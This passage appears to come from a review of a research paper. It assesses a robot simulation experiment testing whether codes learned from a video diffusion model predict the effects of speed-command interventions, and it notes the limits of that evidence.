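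The robot experiment tests whether the learned codes predict the effects of interventions. The researchers changed the robot's speed commands in 100 matched simulations and compared its response over one second with the predicted response. The predictions had the right direction and followed the general course of the response, but they underestimated the immediate effect. This is a more demanding check than judging edited pictures because a simulator provided the correct answer. But the intervention changed the robot's commands, not the diffusion model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses these variables when it generates a video.
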